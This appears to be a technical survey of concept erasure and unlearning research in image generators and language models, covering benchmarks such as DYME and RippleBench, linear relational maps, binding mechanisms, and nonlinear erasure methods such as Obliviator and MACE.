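A style is a quality of a whole picture, so in one sense it is a more abstract target than an object such as a cat. But people can see a style, so it is not abstract in the way "justice" is. A simpler explanation for the result may be that the test pairs Monet with Pissarro and Sisley, whose paintings may resemble Monet's more than a lynx resembles a house cat.

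Even when the right animal appeared, the pictures were often worse. After "cat" was erased, an automatic score for freedom from distortion fell from 88 to between 72 and 75 across the three methods tested. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also preferred those from the unedited model.

Some methods let the user list concepts to protect. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals such as tigers and panthers to this list, pictures of those animals improved. But as the list grew, the model gradually began generating cats again. A tiger has much in common with a cat, so protecting one probably protects part of the other.

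Erasing a target along with its varieties and synonyms worked better than erasing the target alone. The distortion score for related pictures was 71.9 after erasing a single concept and 78.3 after erasing such a group. Adding unrelated concepts instead gave 71.4, so the benefit came from grouping related concepts rather than from erasing more concepts.

### From one series to a whole brand

Someone removing copyrighted characters from a generator may need to erase a single character, a series or everything a brand owns. In *DYME*, Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025) built a benchmark with these three levels from the names of about 300 characters. Their method, also called DYME, trains a small add-on called an adapter for each character and switches on only the adapters needed for a given prompt. For a brand, it switches on the adapters for all of the brand's characters and averages their outputs.

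The table compares DYME with MACE, which makes one permanent edit for the whole set. "Target remains" is the share of pictures in which CLIP still detected at least one of the erased characters. "Others preserved" is the share of pictures of other series or brands for which CLIP's top five predictions all belonged to the right series or brand.

| Erased target | Target remains, DYME | Target remains, MACE | Others preserved, DYME | Others preserved, MACE |
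|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small series | 4.5% | 11.5% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| Medium series | 8.0% | 7.5% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Large series | 17.5% | 5.0% | 51.5% | 7.0% |
| Small brand | 6.5% | 13.0% | 61.5% | 23.5% |
| Medium brand | 24.5% | 3.9% | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| Large brand | 51.0% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

DYME erased larger targets less completely. The scoring may explain much of this, because a picture counts as a failure if CLIP finds even one of the target's characters in it. The largest target has 62 characters, so if CLIP had an independent 1% chance of finding each one in a picture, 46% of the pictures would fail. Averaging the adapters may also matter, because each has less influence when dozens are active.

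MACE, by contrast, removed large brands more completely than small ones, but it also destroyed nearly everything else. The low preservation figures for large brands are partly due to the strict test, which even the unedited model passed only 7.5% of the time.

DYME matches the unedited model's preservation score in every row because its adapters stay off when a prompt doesn't involve an erased character. But like edits to activations, it leaves the original weights intact, so it fails the test of persistence.

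Liu and colleagues also found that adapters for related concepts interfere with each other, because they tend to change the activations in similar directions. DYME therefore trains the adapters to change them in directions closer to perpendicular. On a set of everyday categories, prompts for two erased concepts produced at least one of them in 2% of pictures with this training and 40% without it. For five erased concepts, the rates were 6% and 58.5%. This fits the idea that sibling concepts share a component, which causes interference when an edit must erase several of them at once.

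### How far unlearning spreads in a language model

Tests of unlearning in language models usually measure knowledge of the target topic and a broad sample of general knowledge, but leave out most topics in between. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured these intermediate topics in *RippleBench*. They extracted 584 topics from 1,273 questions about hazardous biology in the existing test WMDP-Bio. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and had a language model write five questions about each article, which gave 352,961 different questions.

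They then calculated the average loss of accuracy at each distance from the target:

R(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over topics at distance x

The distance is either an article's rank in the list or a score for how similar two articles are. For influenza B virus, the first ten articles cover other influenza viruses. Herd immunity ranks between 250 and 500, and articles beyond rank 500 are mostly unrelated.

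The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight lowered accuracy most on topics close to the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy rose as topics got further from it. With ELM, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, accuracy rose smoothly. GradDiff and TAR caused large losses at every distance.

The pattern depended much more on the method than on the model. ELM's curve was nearly the same across four model families, with models of up to 34 billion parameters, and the curve for a method called RMU was nearly the same across the two families tested. A comparison between broad and narrow concepts would therefore need to use the same method for both, because otherwise a difference between methods could look like a difference between concepts.

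The other main finding was that the unlearned models did very badly on the original test questions but much better on new questions about the same or closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave much of the concept in place. If so, a low score on the original test is weak evidence that the model has lost the concept.

The size of the gap is uncertain, however. The correct answer to 44% of the new questions is C, so a model that always chose C would score 44%, well above the 25% expected on a balanced four-option test. This imbalance doesn't affect the curves, which compare the same questions before and after unlearning, but it could widen the gap between two different sets of questions. The gap also looks much smaller when distance is measured by similarity score instead of rank.

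Rinberg and colleagues checked the quality of the new questions with crowd workers and found that it didn't change with distance. But they only compared the new questions with each other, so the original questions may simply have been harder. Rewording the original questions without changing their content would be a better test.

RippleBench also can't show whether the damage spreads up or down a hierarchy, because "virus classification" and "mumps virus" can both be close to the same target, although one is much broader than the other. All the targets come from hazardous biology, so the results don't show whether the curve would be different for an abstract topic.

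### Withholding the word "bird"

Another approach is to keep a category out of the training data. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, did this for one part of a system that answers questions about pictures. The system combines an image network trained only on pictures with a language model trained only on text. The researchers kept both fixed and trained just the small network that converts the image network's output into input for the language model.

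The researchers trained the system on pictures from 1,216 narrow categories, with questions such as "Is there a parrot in this image?" In the strictest version, they left out every question about the 53 broader categories, such as "bird", "animal" and "tool". They then showed the system new pictures and asked about those broader categories.

The system could still answer. With a Qwen3 language model of 8 billion parameters, its macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers, was 78.4, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. In the same test, smaller language models with random weights scored close to chance. The system's knowledge of the missing categories must therefore have come largely from what the language model had learned from text.

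The system could recover "bird" only when the pictures labelled as different birds had something in common. The information that a crow is a bird was not enough by itself. When Xu and colleagues trained systems on scrambled labels, so that "crow" might go with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus, the score on the withheld categories fell to 50.0. When they scrambled labels only within a category, so that "crow" might go with pictures of penguins, the score was 79.8, about the same as with correct labels. Among the 53 categories, those whose members look more alike were also easier to recover.

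This experiment shows that filtering a category's name out of one source of data may achieve little when the narrower categories remain and another source connects them. It did not remove "bird" from the whole system, because the language model had been trained on text about birds.

Xu and colleagues also compared categories at different levels of a hierarchy, so their experiment is the closest of these to a direct test of generality. In one chain, kitchen tools belong to tools, which belong to hardware. The systems recovered categories at the lowest two levels better than those at the top. Taken at face value, this means the most general categories were the easiest to remove by withholding their labels.

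The evidence is thin, though. The top level has only three categories, compared with nine at the middle level and 41 at the lowest. The researchers also did not control for how often each link appeared in the language model's training text. That text may have described a spatula as a kitchen tool far more often than as hardware, so the result could be due to frequency rather than a category's level in the hierarchy.

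### Erasing concreteness is different from erasing "justice"

The experiments so far concern how broad or narrow a concept is. The nearest study of concrete and abstract concepts is *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025), in which 40 German speakers saw three nouns at a time and chose the one least similar to the other two. Their choices across all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns gave a measure of how similar people find each pair. The researchers compared this measure with the distances between the nouns' vectors in five language models, including word2vec and BERT.

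They then removed concreteness from the vectors. Using several hundred other words, they fitted a linear model that predicts a word's vector e from its concreteness rating c, and subtracted the prediction:

e′ = e − (a + c·b)

The fit determines the vectors a and b. With ordinary least squares, the remaining vectors would have zero covariance with the ratings on the words used for fitting, the same condition LEACE satisfies. The researchers used ridge regression, which makes b slightly smaller and can leave a little of the concreteness behind. Unlike LEACE, this method needs a rating for every word it edits.

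Removing concreteness lowered the correlation between human and model similarities by an average of 20.6%. The largest drop was 26%, for word2vec, whose correlation started at 0.53. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity lowered the correlation by at most 7.6%. Concreteness is therefore part of what these vectors share with human judgement, at least for this small set of nouns.

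But removing this dimension is very different from removing an abstract concept. Concreteness is a scale on which every noun has a place, including "table". "Is about justice" is a label that applies to some texts and not to others. Suppose the first coordinate below represents concreteness and the second separates law from affection:

- justice: (−1, 1)
- courtroom: (1, 1)
- love: (−1, −1)
- kiss: (1, −1)

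Erasing concreteness sets the first coordinate to zero. "Justice" and "courtroom" then have the same coordinates, but "justice" can still be told from "kiss" as easily as "courtroom" can. Erasing "is about justice" (here, "justice" and "courtroom") sets the second coordinate to zero. "Justice" and "love" then have the same coordinates, and both are still clearly abstract. The study by Iaia and colleagues corresponds to the first edit, so it can't show whether "justice" is harder to remove than "banana".

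### What a direct test would need

A direct test would remove many concepts that differ in generality or concreteness but are alike in other ways. WordNet depth or human specificity ratings could measure generality, and existing ratings could measure concreteness. The two scales overlap only partly, so an experimenter could include all four combinations of high and low generality and concreteness. Each group would need the same range of word frequencies.

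Every concept would also need a yes-or-no label that applies to the same number of texts, because the number of label values and the number of examples affect erasure whatever the concept is.

A thousand texts about animals vary much more than a thousand texts about dogs, because they cover many species. If "animal" turned out to be harder to erase than "dog" with equal numbers of texts, this variety might be the cause. Choosing unusually similar animal texts could control for this, but variety is part of what makes a concept general, so the control might remove what is being studied.

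The experimenter would then apply the same erasure method to every concept, at the same layers and with the same settings. As a control, they would also make random edits of the same size. LEACE would be a natural choice for activations. A second round could apply a single unlearning method to the weights.

An experiment would need all four tests of clean removal, because the type of concept could affect the results of some and not others. LEACE should defeat linear probes equally well for every concept on the data used to fit it, so any difference in completeness would have to show up with nonlinear probes or on new texts. To measure the behavioural effect, the experimenter would ask the model questions that require the concept, in several wordings. To measure specificity, the experimenter would decide in advance which related concepts should survive, then test separately the concept's parents,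 children, siblings and the concepts that often appear with it.

Testing whether a removal persists would require training the model further with the edit in place and comparing it with a model that never learned the concept. The comparison model would take the most resources, because each concept requires training a new one from scratch on filtered data. This may not be possible for "animal" or "justice", so a practical test might use small models and an artificial hierarchy of concepts in which the experimenter controls every fact.

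## Relations between things, and what removing one would involve

Even a well-controlled test on dogs, animals and justice would leave out relations, because it labels each activation, while a relation such as "is the capital of" holds between two things in a fixed order. "Removing a relation" can also mean at least four different edits, and success with one doesn't imply success with the others.

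### Why a label on one activation is not enough

An activation for "Paris" can have the label "is a capital", or even "is the capital of France", but both labels describe Paris alone. A probe for the relation needs the activations of the city and the country. Joining them into one long vector and training a linear probe doesn't work, because the probe's score is then one number for the city plus another for the country. Whatever the weights,

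score(Paris, France) + score(Tokyo, Japan) = score(Paris, Japan) + score(Tokyo, France)

The two true pairs therefore can't both score above a threshold while the two false pairs score below it.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, discuss an alternative from research on knowledge graphs, a bilinear function that multiplies the two vectors together:

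score(x, y) = xᵀ W y

Suppose the vectors for Paris and France are both (1, 0), those for Tokyo and Japan are both (0, 1), and W is the identity matrix. True pairs then score 1 and false pairs score 0. For a directed relation, W can be asymmetric, so that swapping the two things changes the score.

Linear erasure would not remove the relation in this example. The joined vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) for the true pairs, and (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the false ones. Both groups average (½, ½, ½, ½), so the relation is already linearly guarded. LEACE would therefore leave the vectors unchanged, and the bilinear probe would still classify every pair correctly.

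Linear edits to the separate activations would defeat every bilinear probe only if they made the activations for Paris and Tokyo identical, or those for France and Japan. Real activations have many more dimensions, so the cities could stay distinct in other ways, but the edits would still have to remove the information that matches cities with countries.

### Four possible targets

Suppose someone wants a language model to lose "is the capital of". The table lists four things they could try to erase.

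| Target | What success would look like | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The signal of which relation a question asks about | The model treats a question about France's capital like one about its currency or largest city | Similar relations may depend on the same signal |
| The mapping from subject to object | The model recognises the question but can't get from "France" to "Paris" | Other relations with the same kind of answer may use the same mapping |
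| The stored pairs | The model forgets France–Paris, Japan–Tokyo and the rest, but can still use a capital that the prompt states | Someone has to find every pair, and the model may infer missing ones from related facts |
| The ability to bind two items to roles | Given "Alice loves Bob" and "Carol loves David", the model can't tell whom Carol loves | The model loses much of its ability to use facts in a text, whatever the relation |

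What to remove depends on the purpose. To protect people's privacy, for example, it might be enough to remove the stored pairs of parents and children, and the model could keep its general understanding of parenthood.

### Switching off the neurons for one relation

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to targeting the signal directly. The study covered 12 relations in two Llama 2 models. For each relation, the researchers ranked neurons by how well their outputs distinguished questions about it from questions about other relations. They then set the outputs of the top 3,000 to zero, about 0.4% of the candidate neurons in the smaller model. They tested the edited model on 50 new subjects per relation, so any harm had to come from what the questions had in common, not from particular names.

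Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. But accuracy fell to zero in only one case, the landmark-to-country relation in the 13-billion-parameter model. Switching off more neurons lowered accuracy further, so a relation seems to be spread over many neurons, and some facts seem to depend on those neurons more than others do.

The damage also spread to other relations. Switching off the neurons for "father" reduced accuracy on questions about mothers. The "father" and "mother" sets shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, perhaps partly because the questions named many of the same people. Switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport harmed answers about the athlete's position, but switching off the neurons for position didn't harm answers about sport. Accuracy on some other relations improved.

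These results don't prove that the neurons represent which relation a question asks about. A neuron that helps the model produce the names of parents could also respond differently to questions about fathers and questions about company headquarters. The experiment may therefore have damaged the model's mapping from people to their parents as well as its signal for which relation is being asked about.

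### Relations as linear maps

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known account of the mapping. A language model uses many nonlinear layers to complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one linear map could replace most of that computation for every musician. They called such a map a linear relational embedding, after a method that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton developed around 2000.

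Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject in a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final activation from which the model predicts the object. Near an example s₀, a first-order approximation gives

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobian and the constant part over eight examples of the relation, which gives

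F(s) ≈ βWs + b

The factor β is included because the averaged Jacobian W underestimated how strongly the output responds to the subject. Sakata and colleagues' child-to-parent maps use the same kind of approximation.

The main test is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token. A faithful map can reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the map to find a change in the activation for "Miles Davis" that should make the model answer "guitar". That test replaces one object with another without deleting the relation.

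Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of them. Adding a constant vector to the subject, without the matrix, worked less well. For some relations, such as a company's chief executive, the model answered correctly but the linear map failed. On the project's web page, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer LMs*, they suggest that the range of possible names of people and companies is too large for one activation to encode.

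Linear maps fit grammatical relations best. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested pairs such as a noun and its plural in GPT-J. The full map, including its constant term, was 95% faithful on 14 relations between word forms and 61% faithful on other relations. Without the constant, the figures were 90% and 40%. "Is the plural of" applies to thousands of nouns with unrelated meanings, so even a very general relation can have a simple linear form.

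### The answer may already be in the subject

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, measured how well the approximation holds in a newer model, Olmo-3-7B. They tested the 28 relations in the same dataset that have named subjects, such as people, countries and companies. Faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. Both relations connect concrete, named things, so low concreteness can't explain the difference.

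Rohweder and colleagues could predict much of this variation without using the relation. They built an "entity lens" for each type of subject. For countries, the lens uses the Jacobians for several example countries in the neutral prompt "[country] is known for". When applied to the activation for France, it ranks the model's vocabulary by how strongly France evokes each word compared with the example countries. The score for "capital" is high if the model's answers to questions about capitals tend to rank near the top, even though the prompt never mentions capitals.

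Across the 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Leaving out one type of subject at a time gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80, and controlling for how common the answer words are made little difference. The correlation was weaker in six other models, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69.

A linear map probably works when the subject's activation already makes the answer prominent. The activation for "France", for example, may already encode "Paris" before the model reads any question about capitals. In that case there may be no separate "capital of" mapping to delete, and an edit would have to remove the stored pair by taking Paris out of the representation of France. To name someone's father, the model must use a process that the linear map doesn't capture, so an eraser built from that map would probably miss most of the process.

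The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the score is a poor predictor for relations with very few or very many answers. The map for the gender of a first name is much more faithful than the score predicts, probably because there are only two possible answers. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives are less faithful than predicted, and nearly every subject in those relations has a different answer. This partly supports the earlier suggestion about large ranges of answers, although the number of subjects per answer was only weakly correlated with faithfulness overall (0.36).

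Measuring only the first token also distorts the results. When asked where 91 people studied, Olmo answered "University" for 54 of them, and a map can match that answer without identifying any particular university.

Rohweder and colleagues also split each map into a constant, b, and a part that depends on the subject, βWs, then recombined parts from different maps. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the complete map for capitals gave 12 correct answers. Combining its constant with the subject part of the map for largest cities also gave 12, while the constant alone gave none. For 24 athletes, swapping the subject parts of the maps for "sport" and "position" changed the number of correct answers by at most two.

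In these maps, the constant seems to select the relation, while the subject part supplies information that several relations can use. Editing the constant might therefore remove the signal that specifies the relation but leave the facts in place. Nobody has tried this. Both tests also used closely related pairs of relations, so the subject parts may be less interchangeable for relations that have less in common.

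### One map can serve several relations

If maps for different relations contain the same information, erasing one could damage others. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested for this overlap in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They used GPT-J and two other models, and an extended dataset of 79 relations.

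Many maps worked on relations they had not been fitted to. The three maps for the gender typically associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic were interchangeable, each scoring about 65% on the others' relations. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. Maps that output countries also worked on one another's subjects, which ranged from landmarks to languages. Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly extract a broad property of the subject, such as "gender" or "country", rather than represent a specific relation.

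They also compressed the maps for the original 47 relations. Stored separately, the matrices contain about 788 million numbers, but a joint representation with fewer than a million gave more accurate answers than the Jacobian method. Part of that gain must come from fitting the compressed maps directly to the correct answers. On new subjects from the extended dataset, average accuracy was 42%, compared with 30% for always giving a relation's most common answer.

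This suggests that erasing "the country a landmark is in" might also erase "the country where people speak a language". However, Christ and colleagues tested only whether a map could read the right answer, not whether editing along it changed what the model wrote. The two results differed when Sakata and colleagues applied maps across domains.

A removal method also has to work when someone asks the question differently. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from the activation for the sentence alone. The questions were about the sentence's language, its tense, whether it was subjective and whether it was true. These are properties of one sentence, so they are relations only in the loose sense that a question links the sentence to an answer.

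In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes matched the model's answers well for all four questions. They could already detect language and tense in early layers, whereas subjectivity and truth were clearest in the middle layers. An edit to an early layer might therefore work for tense but be too early for truth.

For truth, Valer and colleagues compared questions answered with "True" or "False", "Valid" or "Invalid", and "Yes" or "No". The choice of answer words made little difference in Llama, but results varied considerably in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, especially in early layers. When the question about language was written in Italian, the probe's score in Llama fell by 6.7 points. Each set of answer words needs its own probe weights, so good scores for all wordings don't show that a single edit would work for all of them.

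### The direction of "is a kind of"

"Animal" is a hypernym (a more general term) of "dog", and "dog" is a hyponym of "animal". As with Gangloff's mathematical structures, the test is whether a model represents which term is more general, not only that the two are related.

A probe's high accuracy on hypernymy can be misleading. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier probe of BERT that was over 90% accurate when only the more general word was missing from the probe's training data, but less than 60% accurate when both words were missing, apparently because it had learned facts about individual words. In their own study of six relations, they found that models represented directed relations such as hypernymy more clearly than symmetric ones such as synonymy, but captured the relations' defining properties only moderately well.

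In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put word pairs from WordNet into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and averaged the activations over each sentence. The model's layers have already combined the two words, so a linear probe can test a single vector for the relation. They kept the probe's training and test words separate.

To test for direction, they swapped the two words in each test sentence and reversed the correct label. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

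| Original label | Accuracy in original order | Accuracy after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 88% | 81% |
| Hyponymy | 89% | 65% |
| Unrelated words | 91% | 91% |

A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer both times, and so would fail on nearly every reversed pair it had got right. The activations therefore contain information about direction. The larger drop for hyponymy shows that they don't represent the two directions equally well. The paper's examples are inconsistent about which word order counts as hypernymy, so it is hard to say which direction the model represents better.

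Diera and Scherp then tried to remove each relation using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. They chose the 256 of its 32,768 features that mattered most to the probe's classifications. Adding the hypernymy features to sentences about unrelated words raised the share that the probe classified as hypernymy by 69 percentage points. Deleting them from real examples of hypernymy changed the probe's label from correct to incorrect in only 35% of cases. For hyponymy, the figures were 75 points and 41%.

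They conclude that hypernymy is encoded redundantly, so other features can still support the correct label after deletion, while hyponymy depends on a more compact set. The difference between 35% and 41% is small, but deletion also reduced the probe's margin for hyponymy about five times as much as its margin for hypernymy. For both relations, deletion left most of the probe's classifications intact. These effects were all measured on the probe, so the model's own answers about dogs and animals might not have changed in the same way.

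### Binding by order of mention

A model learns some facts in training, such as the capital of France. It also has to use facts that appear only in its prompt, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." To answer what Bob eats, it must associate Bob with the pear. Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that models do this partly by tracking the order in which the text states the facts.

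Zhou measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob, and averaged this change over many prompts with different names and foods. The average, which Zhou calls the ordinal vector, represents a move from the first fact to the second. Adding it to the activation for a question about the first person in a new list should make the model answer with the second person's food.

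When the list had four facts, vectors for moving between any two positions produced the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. Position here means the order of the facts, not of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the activation for the question was closer to the pattern for the fact's position than to that for the name's position.

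A sentence like "Alice loves Bob" also requires the model to distinguish the person who loves from the person loved. For these sentences, the activations depended on both the fact's position and the role the question was about.

Disrupting this mechanism would be a poor way to remove one particular relation, though its compactness could make it an attractive target. For lists of four facts, three dimensions contained 69% of the squared length of the changes between questions in Qwen, 52% in Llama and 33% in Gemma. But the dimensions for six relations nearly coincided, and a vector fitted only on "eats" and then rescaled worked almost as well on each of the others as that relation's own vector. Disrupting the mechanism for "loves" would probably disrupt it for "eats" too, while leaving facts learned in training, such as capitals, in place.

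The edit would also have to be made at the right layers. In early layers, the activation mainly represents the person named in the question. In late-middle layers it mainly represents the position of the fact, and near the output, the answer. Zhou moved activations between positions but didn't erase the dimensions, so it is unknown whether the model could use names instead if they were erased.

### An analogy can survive without its word pairs

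Removing the stored pairs from the training data does surprisingly little to remove some relations, even though it seems like the most direct approach. In word vectors, the analogy relating "king" and "queen" still holds after every passage that pairs a masculine word with its feminine counterpart is removed. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain why in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*.

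Their model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and assumes that each attribute affects the word's company independently. Let M(i, j) be how often words i and j appear together, divided by how often they would do so by chance. For any other word a, the model then gives

log M(king, a) − log M(queen, a) = log M(man, a) − log M(woman, a)

"King" and "queen" differ only in gender, as do "man" and "woman", so both sides depend only on the gender of *a*. If a word's vector summarises its row in this table, the difference between "king" and "queen" matches the difference between "man" and "woman".

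With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words, so this equation holds for 256 choices of a. Deleting all the masculine–feminine pairs breaks it only when a is "king", "queen", "man" or "woman". The other 252 choices still contain the same information about gender. In real text, "king" would still appear near "he" and "beard", and "queen" near "she" and "dress".

The formal argument uses the eigenvectors of the table of log M, which determine the word vectors. With d attributes, the leading eigenvalues are of order 2^d, and the deletion changes them by at most order √(2^d). For eight attributes, that is roughly 16 compared with 256, and the gap widens as d grows. The leading eigenvectors, and therefore the word vectors, barely change.

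Korchinski and colleagues checked this with counts from Wikipedia for 10,000 words. For each family of analogies, they zeroed the entries for all matching pairs and rebuilt the vectors, and accuracy on the analogies fell only slightly. They edited a table of counts rather than retraining a language model, but the result shows that a filter can remove every explicit example of a relation and still leave enough indirect evidence to reconstruct it.

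The explanation depends on an attribute that affects the contexts of many words, as gender does. "Is the father of" has no comparable attribute that links Abraham to Isaac, so deleting every passage that mentions both might work better for that pair. Even then, a model could infer the link from other texts, for example if one names Isaac as Jacob's father and another names Abraham as Jacob's paternal grandfather.

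## What survives linear erasure

Linear erasure makes the average activation the same with and without a concept. Two groups of activations can have the same average but be distributed very differently, so a nonlinear probe may still detect the concept when no linear probe can. Newer methods remove much of what is left, but nobody can prove that they remove every trace of the concept from real activations. When the concept is correlated with useful information, no method can remove it completely without losing some of that information too.

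### Equal averages, different distributions

Suppose the concept is "is about an animal". In the first two cases below, the activation is a single number, and its average is zero both for sentences about an animal and for other sentences. In the third, the activation has two coordinates, and both average zero in each group.

- Spread. Sentences about animals give +1 or −1, and other sentences give +3 or −3. Squaring the number identifies the animals.
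- Shape. Sentences about animals give +1 or −1. Other sentences give 0 three times out of four, and otherwise +2 or −2. Both groups have a variance of 1, so comparing their spread doesn't help, but a value of +1 or −1 always means an animal.
- Combination. Each coordinate is +1 or −1. The two have the same sign for animals and opposite signs for everything else. Neither coordinate is any use alone, but their product gives the answer.

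The matching of capitals with countries, which LEACE would leave unchanged, is also a combination.

### Why a kernel does not settle it

One possible remedy is to compute extra features, such as squares and products, and apply linear erasure to the longer vector. A kernel is a function that computes the inner product of two such vectors without constructing them, so the list of features can be very long or infinite.

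The spread example shows what can go wrong. If we map each activation x to the pair (x, x²), the second feature is 1 for animals and 9 for everything else, so LEACE replaces it with a constant. But the first feature still contains x, so a probe can square it to recover the distinction.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, object that two earlier kernel methods, KCE and kSAL, erase only linearly in a kernel's feature space. This stops probes that are linear in those features, but a probe that combines the features nonlinearly may still succeed. According to the paper, full protection would follow only if the features were roughly Gaussian.

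Erasing a concept with a richer kernel does not guarantee that a probe can't recover it. Some kernels, including the common Gaussian one, have so many features that two groups with equal average features must have identical distributions. But this holds only for features computed directly from an activation. The edit changes those features, and a probe can compute new features from the edited vector. The averages of these new features may differ between the groups.

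### Obliviator measures dependence after the edit

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, trains an edit until its output has as little dependence as possible on the unwanted label. If two quantities are independent, no function of one has any covariance with any function of the other. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) turns this into a number by adding up squared covariances over a large family of smooth functions. For n examples, the estimate is

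HSIC ≈ (1/n²) · trace(K H L H)

The matrix K holds the similarity of every pair of edited activations, L holds the similarity of their labels, and H subtracts the averages. The HSIC estimate computed from these matrices is large when examples with similar activations also tend to have the same label. With a suitable kernel, the exact HSIC is zero only if the activations and labels are independent. The functions have to be smooth because a jagged enough function could match any finite set of labels by accident.

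Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a small network, the encoder, to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted label. The same training tries to keep a high HSIC between the output and the information worth keeping, which means the original activations, the encoder's own input and, if available, the labels for a chosen task.
2. It then realigns the output. Among functions of the output that have no covariance with the unwanted label, it finds those that best track the information worth keeping. Their values become the input for a new encoder.

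The realignment matters because an encoder can weaken useful information while removing the concept, and the next encoder might then discard it. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without the repeated steps, leakage stopped falling before it reached chance.

Every round gives one point on a curve of task accuracy against leakage. The researchers measured leakage as the highest accuracy among ten nonlinear probes, three neural networks and seven support vector machines. They erased gender from biographies and race from tweets, using dialect as a stand-in for race. For biographies, the task was to predict profession. For tweets, it was to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user.

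Obliviator reduced leakage to about chance on all three datasets. The best earlier method stayed 12 to 14 percentage points above chance with activations from a BERT model fine-tuned on the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance with ordinary BERT activations. Obliviator took about 73 minutes to erase gender from the fine-tuned BERT without using profession labels, and it spent 70 of those minutes lowering the probes' accuracy from 63% to chance.

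The loss in task accuracy depended heavily on how closely the task and the concept were correlated. In one experiment, the researchers varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and gave sad tweets the opposite share. They used activations from DeepMoji, an older model trained to predict emojis. The table shows how accurately a classifier could still predict sentiment as erasure proceeded.

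| Accuracy of the race probes | 50% share (no correlation) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Without a correlation, nearly complete erasure cost less than one point. With the strongest correlation it cost almost 15.

### Do more capable models lose less?

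Akbari and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with three other models. GPT-2's curve was much like BERT's, but Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B kept more information about profession for the same amount of gender leakage. When Obliviator could use the profession labels, the accuracy of predicting profession from DeepSeek's activations had dropped only a little by the time gender prediction fell to chance. The researchers conclude that more capable models separate gender from profession better, so the amount of profession information lost in erasure depends partly on the model and not only on how gender and profession are correlated in the world.

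That is plausible, but the comparison covers only four models, and their activation vectors also get longer, from 768 numbers in BERT and GPT-2 to 2,048 in Llama and 4,096 in DeepSeek. Longer vectors might make the two concepts easier to separate even if the model were no more capable.

### A probe at chance may just be a poor probe

One side experiment by Akbari and colleagues is a reason for caution about any claim of complete erasure. After they trained a deeper encoder without the realignment step, their neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine was still about 80% accurate. When they compressed the same activations to fewer dimensions, the neural networks caught up. The original activations therefore still contained information about gender that the networks had failed to learn to use.

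LEACE provably prevents every linear probe from recovering the erased concept, at least on the data used to fit LEACE. Obliviator's theory covers what an HSIC of zero would mean, but the evidence that it reaches zero comes from estimates and a limited set of probes.

### MANCE keeps edits near natural activations

Obliviator's output can also have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, so it can't always be put back into the model. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point this out in *MANCE* and propose a method that edits activations in place. It is based on the idea that real text produces activations in only a thin region of the available space. Moving an activation out of this region may damage other concepts, so MANCE is designed to keep edited activations inside it.

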